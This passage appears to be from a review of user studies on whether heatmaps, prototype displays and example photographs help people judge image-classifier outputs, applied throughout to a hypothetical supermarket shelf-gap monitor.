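On everyday photographs, people shown similar training photographs did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM. On dogs, people shown either training photographs or Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than people shown no explanation. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67 percent of the time, more often than any group was with dogs.

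The experts judged everyday photographs. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0 percent of the time, and the six who used similar photographs were right 76.7 percent of the time. Eleven people are too few for firm conclusions, but the results show no sign that expertise made Grad-CAM more useful.

For the ordinary photographs, of which the classifier had labelled half correctly, Nguyen and colleagues also give separate results for right and wrong labels. Converted into over-reliance and under-reliance, in percent, they are:

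| Shown besides the label and confidence score | Everyday: over | Everyday: under | Dogs: over | Dogs: under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.2 | 14.4 | 58.3 | 24.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 40.6 | 10.9 | 60.5 | 22.2 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 39.7 | 13.3 | 67.5 | 21.0 |
| Most conspicuous object | 39.6 | 16.2 | 53.8 | 28.8 |
| Three similar training photographs | 36.7 | 10.7 | 67.0 | 20.4 |

With everyday photographs, showing similar photographs reduced both under-reliance and over-reliance. With photographs of dogs, it reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance, as the explanations did in the invented example.

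The likely reason is that people could see a difference more easily between the birds than between the dogs. The classifier had mislabelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, and the training photographs showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. When it confused two breeds of dog, the training photographs often showed dogs that looked almost the same. Similar photographs might therefore help staff notice when a model has mistaken lemonade for washing-up liquid. They might not help when it has mistaken lemonade for sugar-free lemonade, unless the picture is sharp enough for staff to read the label.

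The classifier was wrong far more often in this experiment than it normally is, so Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would do on the original collections, without adversarial images. They compared people with a simple rule that accepts every label above a certain confidence score. On everyday photographs, the rule was right 80.8 percent of the time, people without explanations 84.8 percent, and people with the best heatmaps 88.8 percent. On dogs, the rule was right 81.1 percent of the time, more often than every group except the one with similar photographs, which was right 82.9 percent of the time.

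So similar photographs harmed people's judgement of dogs in the experiment but gave the best result in the estimate. The classifier correctly and confidently labels about 71 percent of the dog photographs in the original collection. On such photographs, people accepted 97.5 percent of the labels when shown similar photographs and 86.7 percent when not. When the classifier was confident but wrong, they caught 18.8 percent of the errors with similar photographs and 25.9 percent without. A shelf monitor that is usually right could show the same pattern, with the display appearing to help until new packaging or a rearranged aisle made errors common.

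Heatmaps that covered the object well did not make people noticeably more accurate. The correlation between a heatmap's overlap with the object and people's accuracy was 0.22 for Grad-CAM on everyday photographs and close to zero in the other cases. A retailer therefore can't choose a heatmap by how closely it fits the products.

### When it is reasonable to accept a wrong alert

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the AI's output turns out to be right. Their example is a person who is right 60 percent of the time, using an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time. It is sensible for the person to follow the AI when unsure, but the usual definition counts this as over-reliance in the rare case where the AI is wrong.

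They propose calling reliance appropriate if a person follows the AI whenever it can be expected to outperform that person. This expectation can depend on the circumstances. For example, an employee might accept alerts from a well-lit aisle but check those from a cooler with a flickering light.

Another of their examples shows that perfect reliance can go with poor results. Avery is right 80 percent of the time alone and Blake 50 percent. Both work with an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time, but both can tell exactly when it is right. They accept its right answers and otherwise decide for themselves, so Avery's accuracy is

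0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82,

and Blake's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Neither of them over-relies or under-relies.

For a shop, the two error rates help measure how an explanation changes behaviour, but not whether the shelves are fuller. An employee with 300 alerts to check cannot examine each one closely. If the system is usually right, some over-reliance is acceptable because it lets the employee work faster.

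### Heatmaps without information

If a heatmap changes what people do, the cause may be the information in it or just the impression it makes. Researchers can separate the two with a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains no information about the model's output.

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, ran a randomised trial in which people estimated a person's age from a photograph. People became more accurate when they saw a model's estimate. Adding saliency maps to the estimate made no significant difference to their accuracy or trust, whether the maps came from an accurate model, an inaccurate model, or a program that generated them at random without using the photograph.

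The random maps had no clear effect, though they should have made people suspicious. If staff react the same way, a fault in the software that draws the heatmaps could go unnoticed for a long time. But judging age may be an especially hard case, because a highlighted cheek does not help anyone decide whether a person is 34 or 41, and staff might well notice a heatmap that highlights the floor.

The maps of conspicuous objects in Nguyen's experiment were also a kind of placebo, since they did not depend on the classifier. When judging labels on dog photographs, people who saw the maps were as accurate overall as people without explanations, but they rejected more labels, both right and wrong. Nguyen and colleagues think they did so because the maps looked poor. By rejecting more labels, they caught more errors on ordinary dog photographs than people shown any of the real explanations, although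 the maps contained no information about the classifier's errors.

People also respond to the mere belief that an AI is helping them. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) had people solve word puzzles in two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants. Some believed that an adaptive AI was supporting them, but nobody received any support. Those who believed in the AI expected to do better, and still thought so after the puzzles. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023) reports that people performed better and responded faster with a fake AI, even when told to expect poor performance from it.

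These two studies tested a fake AI, not a fake explanation, but they matter for anyone testing heatmaps in a shop. If a manager introduces the display enthusiastically and then compares results before and after, part of any improvement may come from expectations. A fairer comparison would give other staff the same introduction but show them heatmaps from different photographs. This trial should be short because it involves deliberately showing people misleading pictures.

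### What people say and what they do

Questionnaires about confidence or usefulness are not enough to show that explanations help people make better decisions. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which explanations made people more confident or made the AI seem more useful, but they point out that neither necessarily improves decisions.

*Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) recorded opinions and behaviour in a realistic task. The 54 participants used TraffickCam, a search engine that helps investigators of human trafficking identify hotel rooms. It returns photographs of similar rooms, and the user decides which ones show the same hotel. Half could switch on a heatmap of the areas that made two photographs count as similar.

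The heatmaps affected neither accuracy nor confidence. Seven of the 27 people who could switch them on never did. Wazzan and colleagues excluded these seven from the analysis, along with one person from each group who did not finish most of the tasks. The comparison was therefore no longer fully random, because people who choose to use heatmaps may differ from people who don't.

Participants who knew more about how image search works did better and used the heatmaps less, mainly to check a match they had already found. They were also less confident when they had heatmaps than when they didn't. Perhaps the heatmaps showed them how superficial some matches were. In one example, the heatmap highlighted two striped bed scarves, but the stripes were different.

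The task resembles matching a product on a shelf with a reference picture, except that participants had no time limit. If a quarter of them never pressed the button, busy staff may well press it less often. A survey of those staff would then mostly collect opinions about the idea of a heatmap rather than experiences of using one.

### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld mainly argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the AI's answer. In their example, an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. This is much faster than solving the maze, and it can help the person and the AI do better together than either would alone, even if the AI is often wrong.

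A heatmap usually offers nothing comparable to follow. Fok and Weld give two reasons why it rarely helps people catch errors:

- The AI may be wrong for a reason that looks good. A heatmap on the label of the lemonade bottle looks sensible even when the model has confused the lemonade with another flavour.
- The AI may be right for a reason that looks bad. If the heatmap for a real gap highlights the price rail, an employee may reject a correct alert. An employee who avoids this mistake still has to look at the shelf, so the heatmap has saved no time.

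Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In the five where the explanations allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the others, including HIVE, a study of heatmaps and prototype displays, people and AI together did not outperform the better of the two. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so without explanations. This striking pattern supports the theory but does not test it, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already published.

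They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. If a drawn path leads out of the maze, it doesn't matter whether the AI found the exit that way. Faithfulness matters more for predicting how a model will behave elsewhere, such as on the promotional stand.

The argument applies well to shelf gaps because employees can already check an alert by looking at the output overlay. If the photograph is an hour old, they can look at the shelf to see whether there is a gap.

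But Fok and Weld note that a path through a wall shows only that the AI's answer is unsupported; the maze may still have an exit. Similarly, staff have nothing to check where the model has missed a gap. To check a claim that the lemonade gap is the most urgent of three, staff would need pictures of all three.

A missed scan is harder to verify. When the system flags an item as bagged without a scan, the shopper needs to know what the scanner registered, but an outline around the shopper's hand and a bottle only identifies the item. A shopper with one bottle can look for it in the list on the screen, but a shopper with six similar bottles has to count them and may already have packed some. A saliency map over the hand gives the shopper nothing to check, and a replay of the moment helps only if it shows whether the scanner responded. An attendant who can empty the bag and compare its contents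 with the list can check more easily, though the shopper may find this humiliating.

### Boxes around the evidence

Documents are a good test of this argument because people can read the evidence for themselves. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that answers questions about scanned pages. The model first produces a heatmap of the areas relevant to the question, then draws a box around the predicted location of the answer. It reads the answer from the box alone, so the box shows everything it used in this last step.

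Seventeen volunteers, most of them students, each judged four right and two wrong answers from the model. They rejected 12 percent of the right answers (under-reliance) and accepted 9 percent of the wrong ones (over-reliance). They then saw six more pages with the heatmap and the box but without the model's answer, and had to answer the questions themselves. They answered correctly in 88 percent of the cases where the model had been right and in 15 percent of those where it had been wrong.

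In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked for an expense in a table. It put the box in the right place but misread "10,596" as "10,646", so anyone who looks in the box can see the mistake. A shelf monitor that reads price labels could show staff a similar box, and they could check the price in a second or two.

The study had no group without boxes, so people might have done as well with just the page and the answer. The 9 percent is also based on only two wrong answers per person, or 34 judgements in all. Participants agreed the box had helped them verify answers (6 out of 7), but were roughly neutral on whether the heatmap matched where they would have looked (3.7 out of 7). They also said they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong. Indrehus and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations do not lead to blind trust, although it is only what people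 said they would do.

The design would make people better at spotting the model's errors, but it also made the model less accurate. On one collection of documents, its answers scored 0.43, compared with 0.77 for the model it was based on, using a measure that gives partial credit for small spelling errors. On a larger collection, it scored 0.78 and the original model scored 0.92.

### Factory workers and radiologists

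The evidence closest to a shop setting comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had workers inspect 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defective boards. The workers had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per photograph. All of them saw the AI's quality score, from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap.

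Workers with heatmaps performed 7.7 percentage points better than workers with only the score (95 percent confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). In a second experiment, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 X-ray images, and heatmaps improved their performance by 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3).

These results are more relevant to store staff than most, because the workers did a version of their real job under time pressure, knew the products and had no special training in AI. The factory heatmaps had a different purpose from those in the experiments where heatmaps made no difference, which may explain the apparent contradiction. They marked where a board differed from a faultless one, so a worker could look there and see whether a component was missing. Fok and Weld's theory would predict that such a heatmap helps. The nearest equivalent in a shop is the overlay that marks a suspected gap, not a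 saliency map that explains why the model marked it.

The comparison group saw only a number, with no indication of where the defect might be. Store staff who already see the overlay would have less to gain. The AI in the factory was also very accurate, averaging 95.6 percent over faultless and defective boards. Workers could improve a lot just by following it more often, so the 7.7 points alone do not show that they caught more of its errors.

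No meta-analysis from 2025 or 2026 seems to have isolated the effect of visual explanations on reliance. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that 76 of 87 studies reported positive outcomes when people worked with AI instead of alone. Explanations or information about uncertainty were prominent in 53 studies and had both positive and negative effects. Like Müller's review, it gives no average effect of explanations.

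### Asking for a judgement first

If people tend to adopt the model's answer, one possible remedy is to make them think before they see it, for example by having them state their own judgement first or wait some seconds before an explanation appears. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment with similar measures, in which people accepted fewer wrong outputs but also fewer right ones. In the invented example, a worker who became more cautious might accept 62 right alerts and 2 wrong ones. Over-reliance would fall to 10 percent, but the worker would still make 80 correct decisions (accepting 62 right alerts and rejecting 18 wrong ones) and would now overlook 18 gaps.

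Participants in that experiment also performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. Fok and Weld add that cognitive forcing takes time and effort. Ten extra seconds for each of 100 alerts would add up to almost 17 minutes.

If shelf alerts show staff only photographs in which the model has found a gap, staff know its answer before they look. To get an independent judgement, the store would have to mix in photographs without alerts and hide the overlay until the employee had answered. This would take still more time, but it could uncover gaps that the model had missed.

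### Making the check cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to make checking easier. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong, and that many explanations fail because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task alone.

They tested this in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people were in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted as an explanation. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

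In small mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance, with an estimated effect close to zero. In mazes of 25 by 25, the effect was too uncertain to support a conclusion. In mazes of 50 by 50, the highlighted path clearly reduced over-reliance. The estimated reduction was 1.74, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.89 to 2.76. These figures are coefficients from the paper's statistical model, not percentages.

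When the AI's path appeared as written directions such as "left, left, up", people accepted more wrong suggestions than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. When the highlight turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

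Checking a photograph for a shelf gap is more like solving the small maze. People can see the answer almost at once, so an explanation saves them little work. Finding one misplaced carton among several hundred products is more like the large maze, and a box around the carton could save a lot of searching. Staff and the store also have different incentives. An employee who accepts a false alert has to walk to the shelf, while the store bears most of the cost of a gap that nobody fills.

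The maze experiments favored explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible error. Saliency maps do not mark a model's mistakes in this way. The blue highlight is an even more favorable case, because software that can detect that a path crosses a wall could withhold the suggestion. A practical version for shelf alerts would show an enlarged picture of the suspected gap beside a picture of the same spot when full, so staff could compare the two at a glance without knowing anything about the model.

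### Scores beside explanations

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studies models that answer questions about images and justify their answers in words. Such a justification can persuade people even when it is wrong, especially if they cannot check the answer because they are blind or have no access to the image. The researchers therefore added two scores for explanation quality.

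Visual fidelity is the share of details in the explanation that a second model confirms when it checks them against the image. Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation rules out other answers. In one example, the model claimed that a photograph had been taken at noon, although the correct answer was afternoon. Its explanation mentioned a clock but not the time on it. A program estimated how strongly the explanation supported each answer and got 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and 0.01 for morning. The contrastiveness is the share that belongs to the model's answer:

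0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01) = 0.57.

The visual fidelity was 0.50, so the product of the two scores was only about 0.29. A user who saw this number would have some reason to doubt the explanation, even if it sounded convincing.

In a user study, participants judged whether the model's answer was right without seeing the image. Showing the combined score beside the explanation raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced the share of wrong answers they believed by 15.4 points. The scores thus reduced over-reliance and improved decisions overall, whereas the cognitive forcing measures did not do both.

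They require extra computation, because other models must generate and check questions about each explanation. They are also less reliable on some kinds of image. On a collection of everyday images, right answers scored on average 0.30 higher than wrong ones. On photographs that blind people had taken with their phones, the difference was only 0.06, and for one of the three models tested, wrong answers scored higher than right ones. Photographs from a shop, with glare, bad angles and half-hidden products, may resemble the phone pictures more closely.

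Staff who can see the shelf need such a score less than a manager who gets a text saying aisle 4 needs refilling. The photograph itself might help the manager more, and it costs almost nothing to send.

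## Studies of prototype displays

A heatmap gives an employee a single picture to interpret, while a prototype display adds a second one for comparison. People often teach each other this way. A manager might point a new employee to a dark corner of the drinks shelf and say that it looks just like the gap they filled yesterday. The employee can follow this without knowing about gradients or feature maps. The second picture might also give people something to check, which Fok and Weld consider essential for an explanation to improve a decision.

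People who try such displays often like them. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), users of a bird identification app compared several kinds of explanation, and 14 of them named prototypes as a favourite. Two said the display matched how they think about birds, and another said birders teach each other this way. Their complaints were mostly minor, but one, that the display was cluttered and hard to see on a small screen, matters in a shop aisle. In a survey of 34 people for *CoProNN* (2024), 59 percent said they had understood its prototype explanations without further instructions. When people had to classify images themselves, there was only a trend towards higher accuracy with the explanations.

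The method in *This Looks Like Those* (2023) shows several image patches for each prototype to help viewers see what the patches have in common, such as a long beak or a spotted belly. For a store shelf, three patches showing the corner of a gap, with different bottles but the same price rail, would be more informative than one.

### Accepting right and wrong predictions

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, gave people the same tasks with saliency maps and with prototype displays. (This is a different Kim from the one who studied captions on photographs.) They chose two methods of each type:

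- Grad-CAM computes a heatmap for a finished classifier.
- BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the photograph, so it comes with its own heatmap.
- ProtoPNet is a classifier that compares parts of the photograph with stored patches, ten for each class. ProtoSeg adapts this approach to segmentation.
- ProtoTree arranges its patches in a decision tree. At each step it checks whether a patch is present in the photograph, and the answers lead to a class.

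The researchers ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each, 950 people in all. On average, participants rated their experience with machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics. The main comparison used photographs of 200 bird species. Participants did not see the species names, so they had to rely on the explanations instead of their own knowledge of birds.

Kim and colleagues had to simplify both prototype displays. ProtoPNet's full explanation of one prediction has ten patches with their source photographs, heatmaps, similarity scores and weights, but participants saw little more than the matching patches. ProtoTree has 511 decision points, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants made only the last two decisions.

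In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. The table gives the percentage of predictions they believed.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 |
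| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 |

The third column shows over-reliance, which is above 50 percent for every method. The last column would be 100 if people could perfectly tell right predictions from wrong ones, and 0 if the explanations didn't help them at all. One prototype method did best and the other did worst, so the type of display matters less than how a method implements it.

Kim and colleagues attribute the high over-reliance to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as support for what one already believes. A general habit of answering "yes" would produce the same pattern. A comparison group without explanations could in principle have shown which was responsible, but with the species names hidden, its members would have had no basis for their answers.

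In the distinction task, participants saw four possible predictions for a photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. When the model was right, participants picked correctly 71.2 percent of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5 percent with ProtoPNet, 45.6 percent with BagNet and 33.8 percent with ProtoTree. When the model was wrong, this fell to 26.4 percent with Grad-CAM and 32.0 percent with BagNet. The researchers did not test the prototype methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, on photographs the model got wrong.

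Grad-CAM was near the bottom in the first task and at the top in the second, perhaps because four heatmaps are easier to compare than four sets of patches. The ProtoPNet studies took 13.6 minutes on average and the Grad-CAM studies took 6.9. A shelf monitor shows staff one alert at a time, which is closer to the agreement task, where ProtoPNet did best. Even in that task, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions.

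Participants probably did poorly with ProtoTree because they had trouble judging whether a patch was present in the photograph. The tree itself seems a less likely cause, since they got 86.5 percent of the answers right on a simple practice tree.

*HIVE* asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to one with explanations. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 points more accurate for identifying birds, 8.2 points for recognising objects at an automatic grocery checkout, and 10.9 points for a self-driving car. Participants were therefore willing to give up a good deal of accuracy for explanations that had barely helped them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

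### Guessing a class from its prototypes

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) used everyday objects, which people can recognize without expert knowledge. Fifteen people looked at prototypes and guessed which of ten classes they belonged to. They were right 98 percent of the time with ProtoPNet and 55 percent with ProtoTree. After learning the correct class, they judged each prototype separately. Only 27 percent of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20 percent of ProtoTree's were rated totally useful for identifying the class.

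A near-perfect score is possible even when most patches are mediocre, because one or two clear ones are enough. Among ProtoPNet's ten patches for "snowmobile", two showed the whole vehicle, three showed skis and three showed background. Anyone who sees the whole vehicle can ignore the other patches. ProtoTree uses the patches near the top of its tree for many classes. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that the patches on the path to "snowmobile" almost suggested an aeroplane until the last one, which contained snow.

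The game tests whether people recognise the class, but not whether they can predict what the model would do with a new photograph. With patches from a shelf monitor, the game would be trivial, since nobody would confuse empty shelf with bottles, however badly the monitor worked.

Participants may also give low usefulness ratings to patches that correctly show what the model relies on. A background patch does not help anyone identify a snowmobile, but it may reveal that the model relies on snow. In a test with computer-generated shapes, all of ProtoPNet's patches for one class lay on the background, and the model still classified the images accurately. Those patches may have correctly shown that the model relied on the background, even though they look like a fault in the explanation.

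In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023), online workers saw a photograph and the ten prototypes that responded most strongly to it, then guessed which class the model had chosen. They guessed ProtoPNet's choice correctly 96.0 percent of the time.

This score of 96 percent is the highest in any of the prediction experiments, but people could have achieved it without looking at the pictures. Each patch came with a class number and a confidence value, and the patches were sorted from highest confidence to lowest. Someone who chose the class number that appeared most often near the top would usually have been right. Davoodi and colleagues also left out photographs for which the ten patches alone would have led the model to a different answer. With ProtoPool, a related method, only 12 percent of the model's decisions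 about birds stayed the same when it could use just ten patches. The score therefore shows that people can work out the model's answer from a list of class numbers and confidence values. A shelf monitor could report the result as a single confidence score and leave out the patches.

### Similar to the network, similar to a person

A prototype display makes sense only if the patches the network scores as similar look similar to people. In *HIVE*, participants also rated how similar the matched patches were. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the model's similarity scores (0.06).

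For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues report rank correlations of −0.25 (p = 0.49) and −0.52 (p = 0.12) in two studies, neither significant. They interpret a negative correlation as agreement, presumably because rank 1 is the closest match. These p-values are what the correlations would give with only ten data points. A correlation of −0.52 could reflect considerable agreement that such a small sample cannot confirm, so the evidence of a gap is much weaker for ProtoPNet than for ProtoTree.

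Davoodi and colleagues provide better evidence. They object that *HIVE* used fine-grained ratings, which people interpret differently, and rectangular frames, which can include parts of the photograph that the model did not match. They instead outlined the matching area closely and asked simpler questions. People chose which of two patches showed a relevant, identifying part of the object, and which of two matches paired regions showing the same thing. They could also answer "both" or "none".

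| Method | Patch acceptable on its own (percent) | Match acceptable (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 |

TesNet, another relative of ProtoPNet, had the best matches of the seven methods in the study, but people still rejected more than half of them. The employee may therefore see a clear picture of a gap corner beside a piece of shelf that looks nothing like it. PiPS also marks its matches with square boxes, so it may have the same problem with frames.

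Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that similarity as a network computes it can differ greatly from similarity as people see it. They trained ProtoPNets on the bird photographs and tested whether what the network scores as similar also looks similar to a person, and vice versa.

In the first experiment, the researchers took a photograph in which the network had correctly matched a bird's head to a patch of another bird's head. They then changed the colour values in small areas of the photograph by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, too little for people to see. The network now matched the head patch to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity score. It still named the right species, so a person who checked only the prediction would not have noticed the wrong match.

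The first experiment required deliberate tampering, but the second tested a problem that could arise by accident. Before training, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as strongly compressed JPEG files, which left faint traces that people hardly notice. After training, compressed photographs of these species matched their prototypes well, but the similarity scores fell sharply for the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to a person. The network had learned to use the compression traces, and the display did not show this.

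Suppose a retailer took most of its photographs of gaps with old cameras that compress images heavily, and most of those of full shelves with new ones. The model might learn to recognise the old cameras. The display would still show the corner of one gap beside the corner of another, and staff would conclude that the model recognises gaps. Once the retailer replaced its old cameras, the model could start to miss gaps.

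Hoffmann and colleagues present selected examples and do not measure how often such failures occur. They describe their paper as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are useful in general. Varying the training images made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate. ProtoSeg computes similarity in almost the same way as ProtoPNet, so it may share the weakness, but nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with segmentation.

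Newer methods may have narrowed the gap. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) describe a method that assigns each point of an image to exactly one visual part, such as a wheel. They tested it by taking one labelled part of an object and searching for the same part in other photographs. It did better on most measures than other methods that learn without labels, which suggests that its measure of similarity is closer to a person's judgement. They also report a user study confirming that its parts are more consistent across images than those of methods that depend on language.

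Even consistent parts explain only the first step of the model's decision. Someone who knows where the model detects a price rail still has to find out whether the rail leads the model to report a gap.

### Ratings of segmentation prototypes

All of these experiments used models that recognise or describe images. For segmentation, the only user test of prototypes appears to be the survey by Adamczyk and colleagues for PiPS, which adds prototype explanations to a finished model. Twenty-six people aged 20 to 50, with no specific background, read instructions and looked at examples before filling in an online form. They rated displays for photographs of everyday scenes from 1 to 5 on three questions.

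| Question | Meaning of 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How similar is the prototype to elements of the photograph? | partially similar | 3.15 | 1.08 |
| Do the prototypes in a row represent one coherent idea? | partially consistent | 3.56 | 1.06 |
| Does the prototype represent a feature that is visible in the photograph? | hard to tell | 3.60 | 1.01 |

Similarity received the lowest rating, though the whole display depends on it. People rated the prototypes as little more than "partially similar" to what they were supposed to match. This agrees with the results for classifiers, where people accepted many of the patches but fewer of the matches.

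Adamczyk and colleagues report that all three means are significantly above 3, but the result for similarity (p = 0.043) is fragile and much weaker than the other two. They used a signed-rank test, which ranks the ratings by their distance from 3 and adds up the ranks of those above it. With one value from each of the 26 people, the sum could be at most 26 × 27 ÷ 2 = 351. They report 3,410.5, so the test must have treated several ratings from each person as independent. One person's ratings tend to resemble each other, and an analysis that allowed for this might not find the similarity rating significantly above 3.

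Ratings also differed significantly between photographs on all three questions, so a display that works for a bus may not work for a potted plant. The survey included no photographs of shelves or groceries.

Participants in the survey did not have to predict a mask or reject a wrong one, so it measured only their impressions of the display. There were also no ratings of other explanations for comparison, so it is hard to say whether 3.6 is a good score. Randomly chosen patches from other photographs of buses might also have scored well on visible features, since most buses have wheels and windows.

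More demanding tests exist for classifiers. *EPIC* (2025), an earlier prototype method that shares two authors with PiPS, was tested in two ways. In one test, participants judged whether the model's predictions were right. In the other, they saw explanations for the two most likely classes and were asked which one the model had chosen. The paper reports that people agreed with right predictions significantly more often than chance. That alone is weak evidence that the explanations help, because participants in *HIVE* agreed with most right predictions and also with most wrong ones.

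*ProDG* (2026) tested whether participants could distinguish between two kinds of explanation, one built from the classes that the model responded to most strongly and the other from random classes. They did significantly better than chance on everyday photographs and found birds harder. With everyday photographs, participants may only need to notice that a patch shows the wrong kind of object.

The first test in *EPIC* would suit a shelf monitor best. Staff would say which alerts they would act on, with and without seeing prototypes. Many of the alerts would be wrong.

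### Plain example photographs

Instead of patches, a retailer could show staff a selection of photographs with the model's results. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested how much this helps people in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in whether one pair of legs is further in or further out. In the training pictures, the two animals also tended to have different block colours and shapes, so the classifier learned to use those features too.

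The researchers recruited 240 people with academic degrees, who watched three short videos about the task, and analysed the answers of 192. Each person saw one of three displays:

- a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, from "very certain" that the animal is a Peeky to "very certain" that it is a Stretchy
- rows of counterfactuals, in which a picture gradually changes until the classifier gives the other answer
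- rows of example pictures with highlighted regions, where each row stands for a concept that a program had found inside the network

Participants then said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. Guessing would give 50 percent. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Attribute | Relevant? | Grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | yes | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
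| Colour of the animal | yes | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Shape of the blocks | yes | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | no | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | no | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

The grid and the counterfactuals did not differ significantly overall. Counterfactuals better revealed the role of colour, but they also changed the background very slightly, and some people took this as a sign that the background mattered.

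The concept display resembles a prototype display, and people who used it did worse than chance. Many expected it to highlight a relevant feature completely and every time. One participant reasoned that if the legs mattered, the display would highlight only the legs and spine, but it always highlighted at least the whole animal. Others could not tell whether a highlighted animal meant that its colour, shape or posture mattered. A highlighted patch of a lemonade bottle would raise the same question.

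Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that processes patches separately cannot explain a feature such as the position of the legs relative to the spine, though they did not test ProtoPNet or related methods. Identifying a gap on a shop shelf also depends on relative position. A dark patch may be an empty space between two bottles or the shadow behind a full row, and a close-up of the patch may not show which.

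The grid needs only the photographs and the model's scores. For a shelf monitor, a program could sort a week's photographs from "certainly a gap" to "certainly full" and print them on one sheet. Staff might notice that every photograph at the "gap" end shows a bare price rail. At the "full" end, they might find real gaps that the model missed, which would never appear in a display shown only with alerts.

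The experiment was easier in one respect than the task store staff would face, because its questions named the attributes, whereas staff would have to think of the price rail themselves. The grid also did little to reveal the colour bias, which was weaker than the effect of the legs. Participants who expected every picture to fit a rule usually missed the bias, because both kinds of animal included blue and red ones. In pilot studies, people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so a manager who notices a problem may still not act on it.

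*User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision*, Schüßler's doctoral thesis, includes this experiment and the saliency study by Alqaraawi and colleagues. It concludes that simple examples can be as effective overall as more sophisticated explanations. They are also easier to implement, and the thesis recommends them as the benchmark for any new method. The choice of examples still matters. In Nguyen's experiment, similar training photographs helped people judge labels for everyday photographs but not for dog breeds.

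Concept displays have improved since 2022. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for named features, such as "yellow beak", and marks where the classifier responds to them. In its user study, 58 people saw a photograph with one highlighted concept and chose the best match from five candidates, each illustrated by ten typical examples. They chose correctly 72.1 percent of the time with ConEx, 58.5 percent with an older method called ACE and 34.3 percent with another called MCD.

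Participants could select up to three candidates or none. If a selection of three counted as correct whenever it included the right one, participants could have scored 60 percent by guessing, so only the differences between the methods are easy to interpret. Participants also said they recognised 62 percent of MCD's concepts and 50 percent of ACE's, although they had matched MCD's far less accurately. This suggests that people can find a concept familiar even when they cannot tell where it appears in a photograph.

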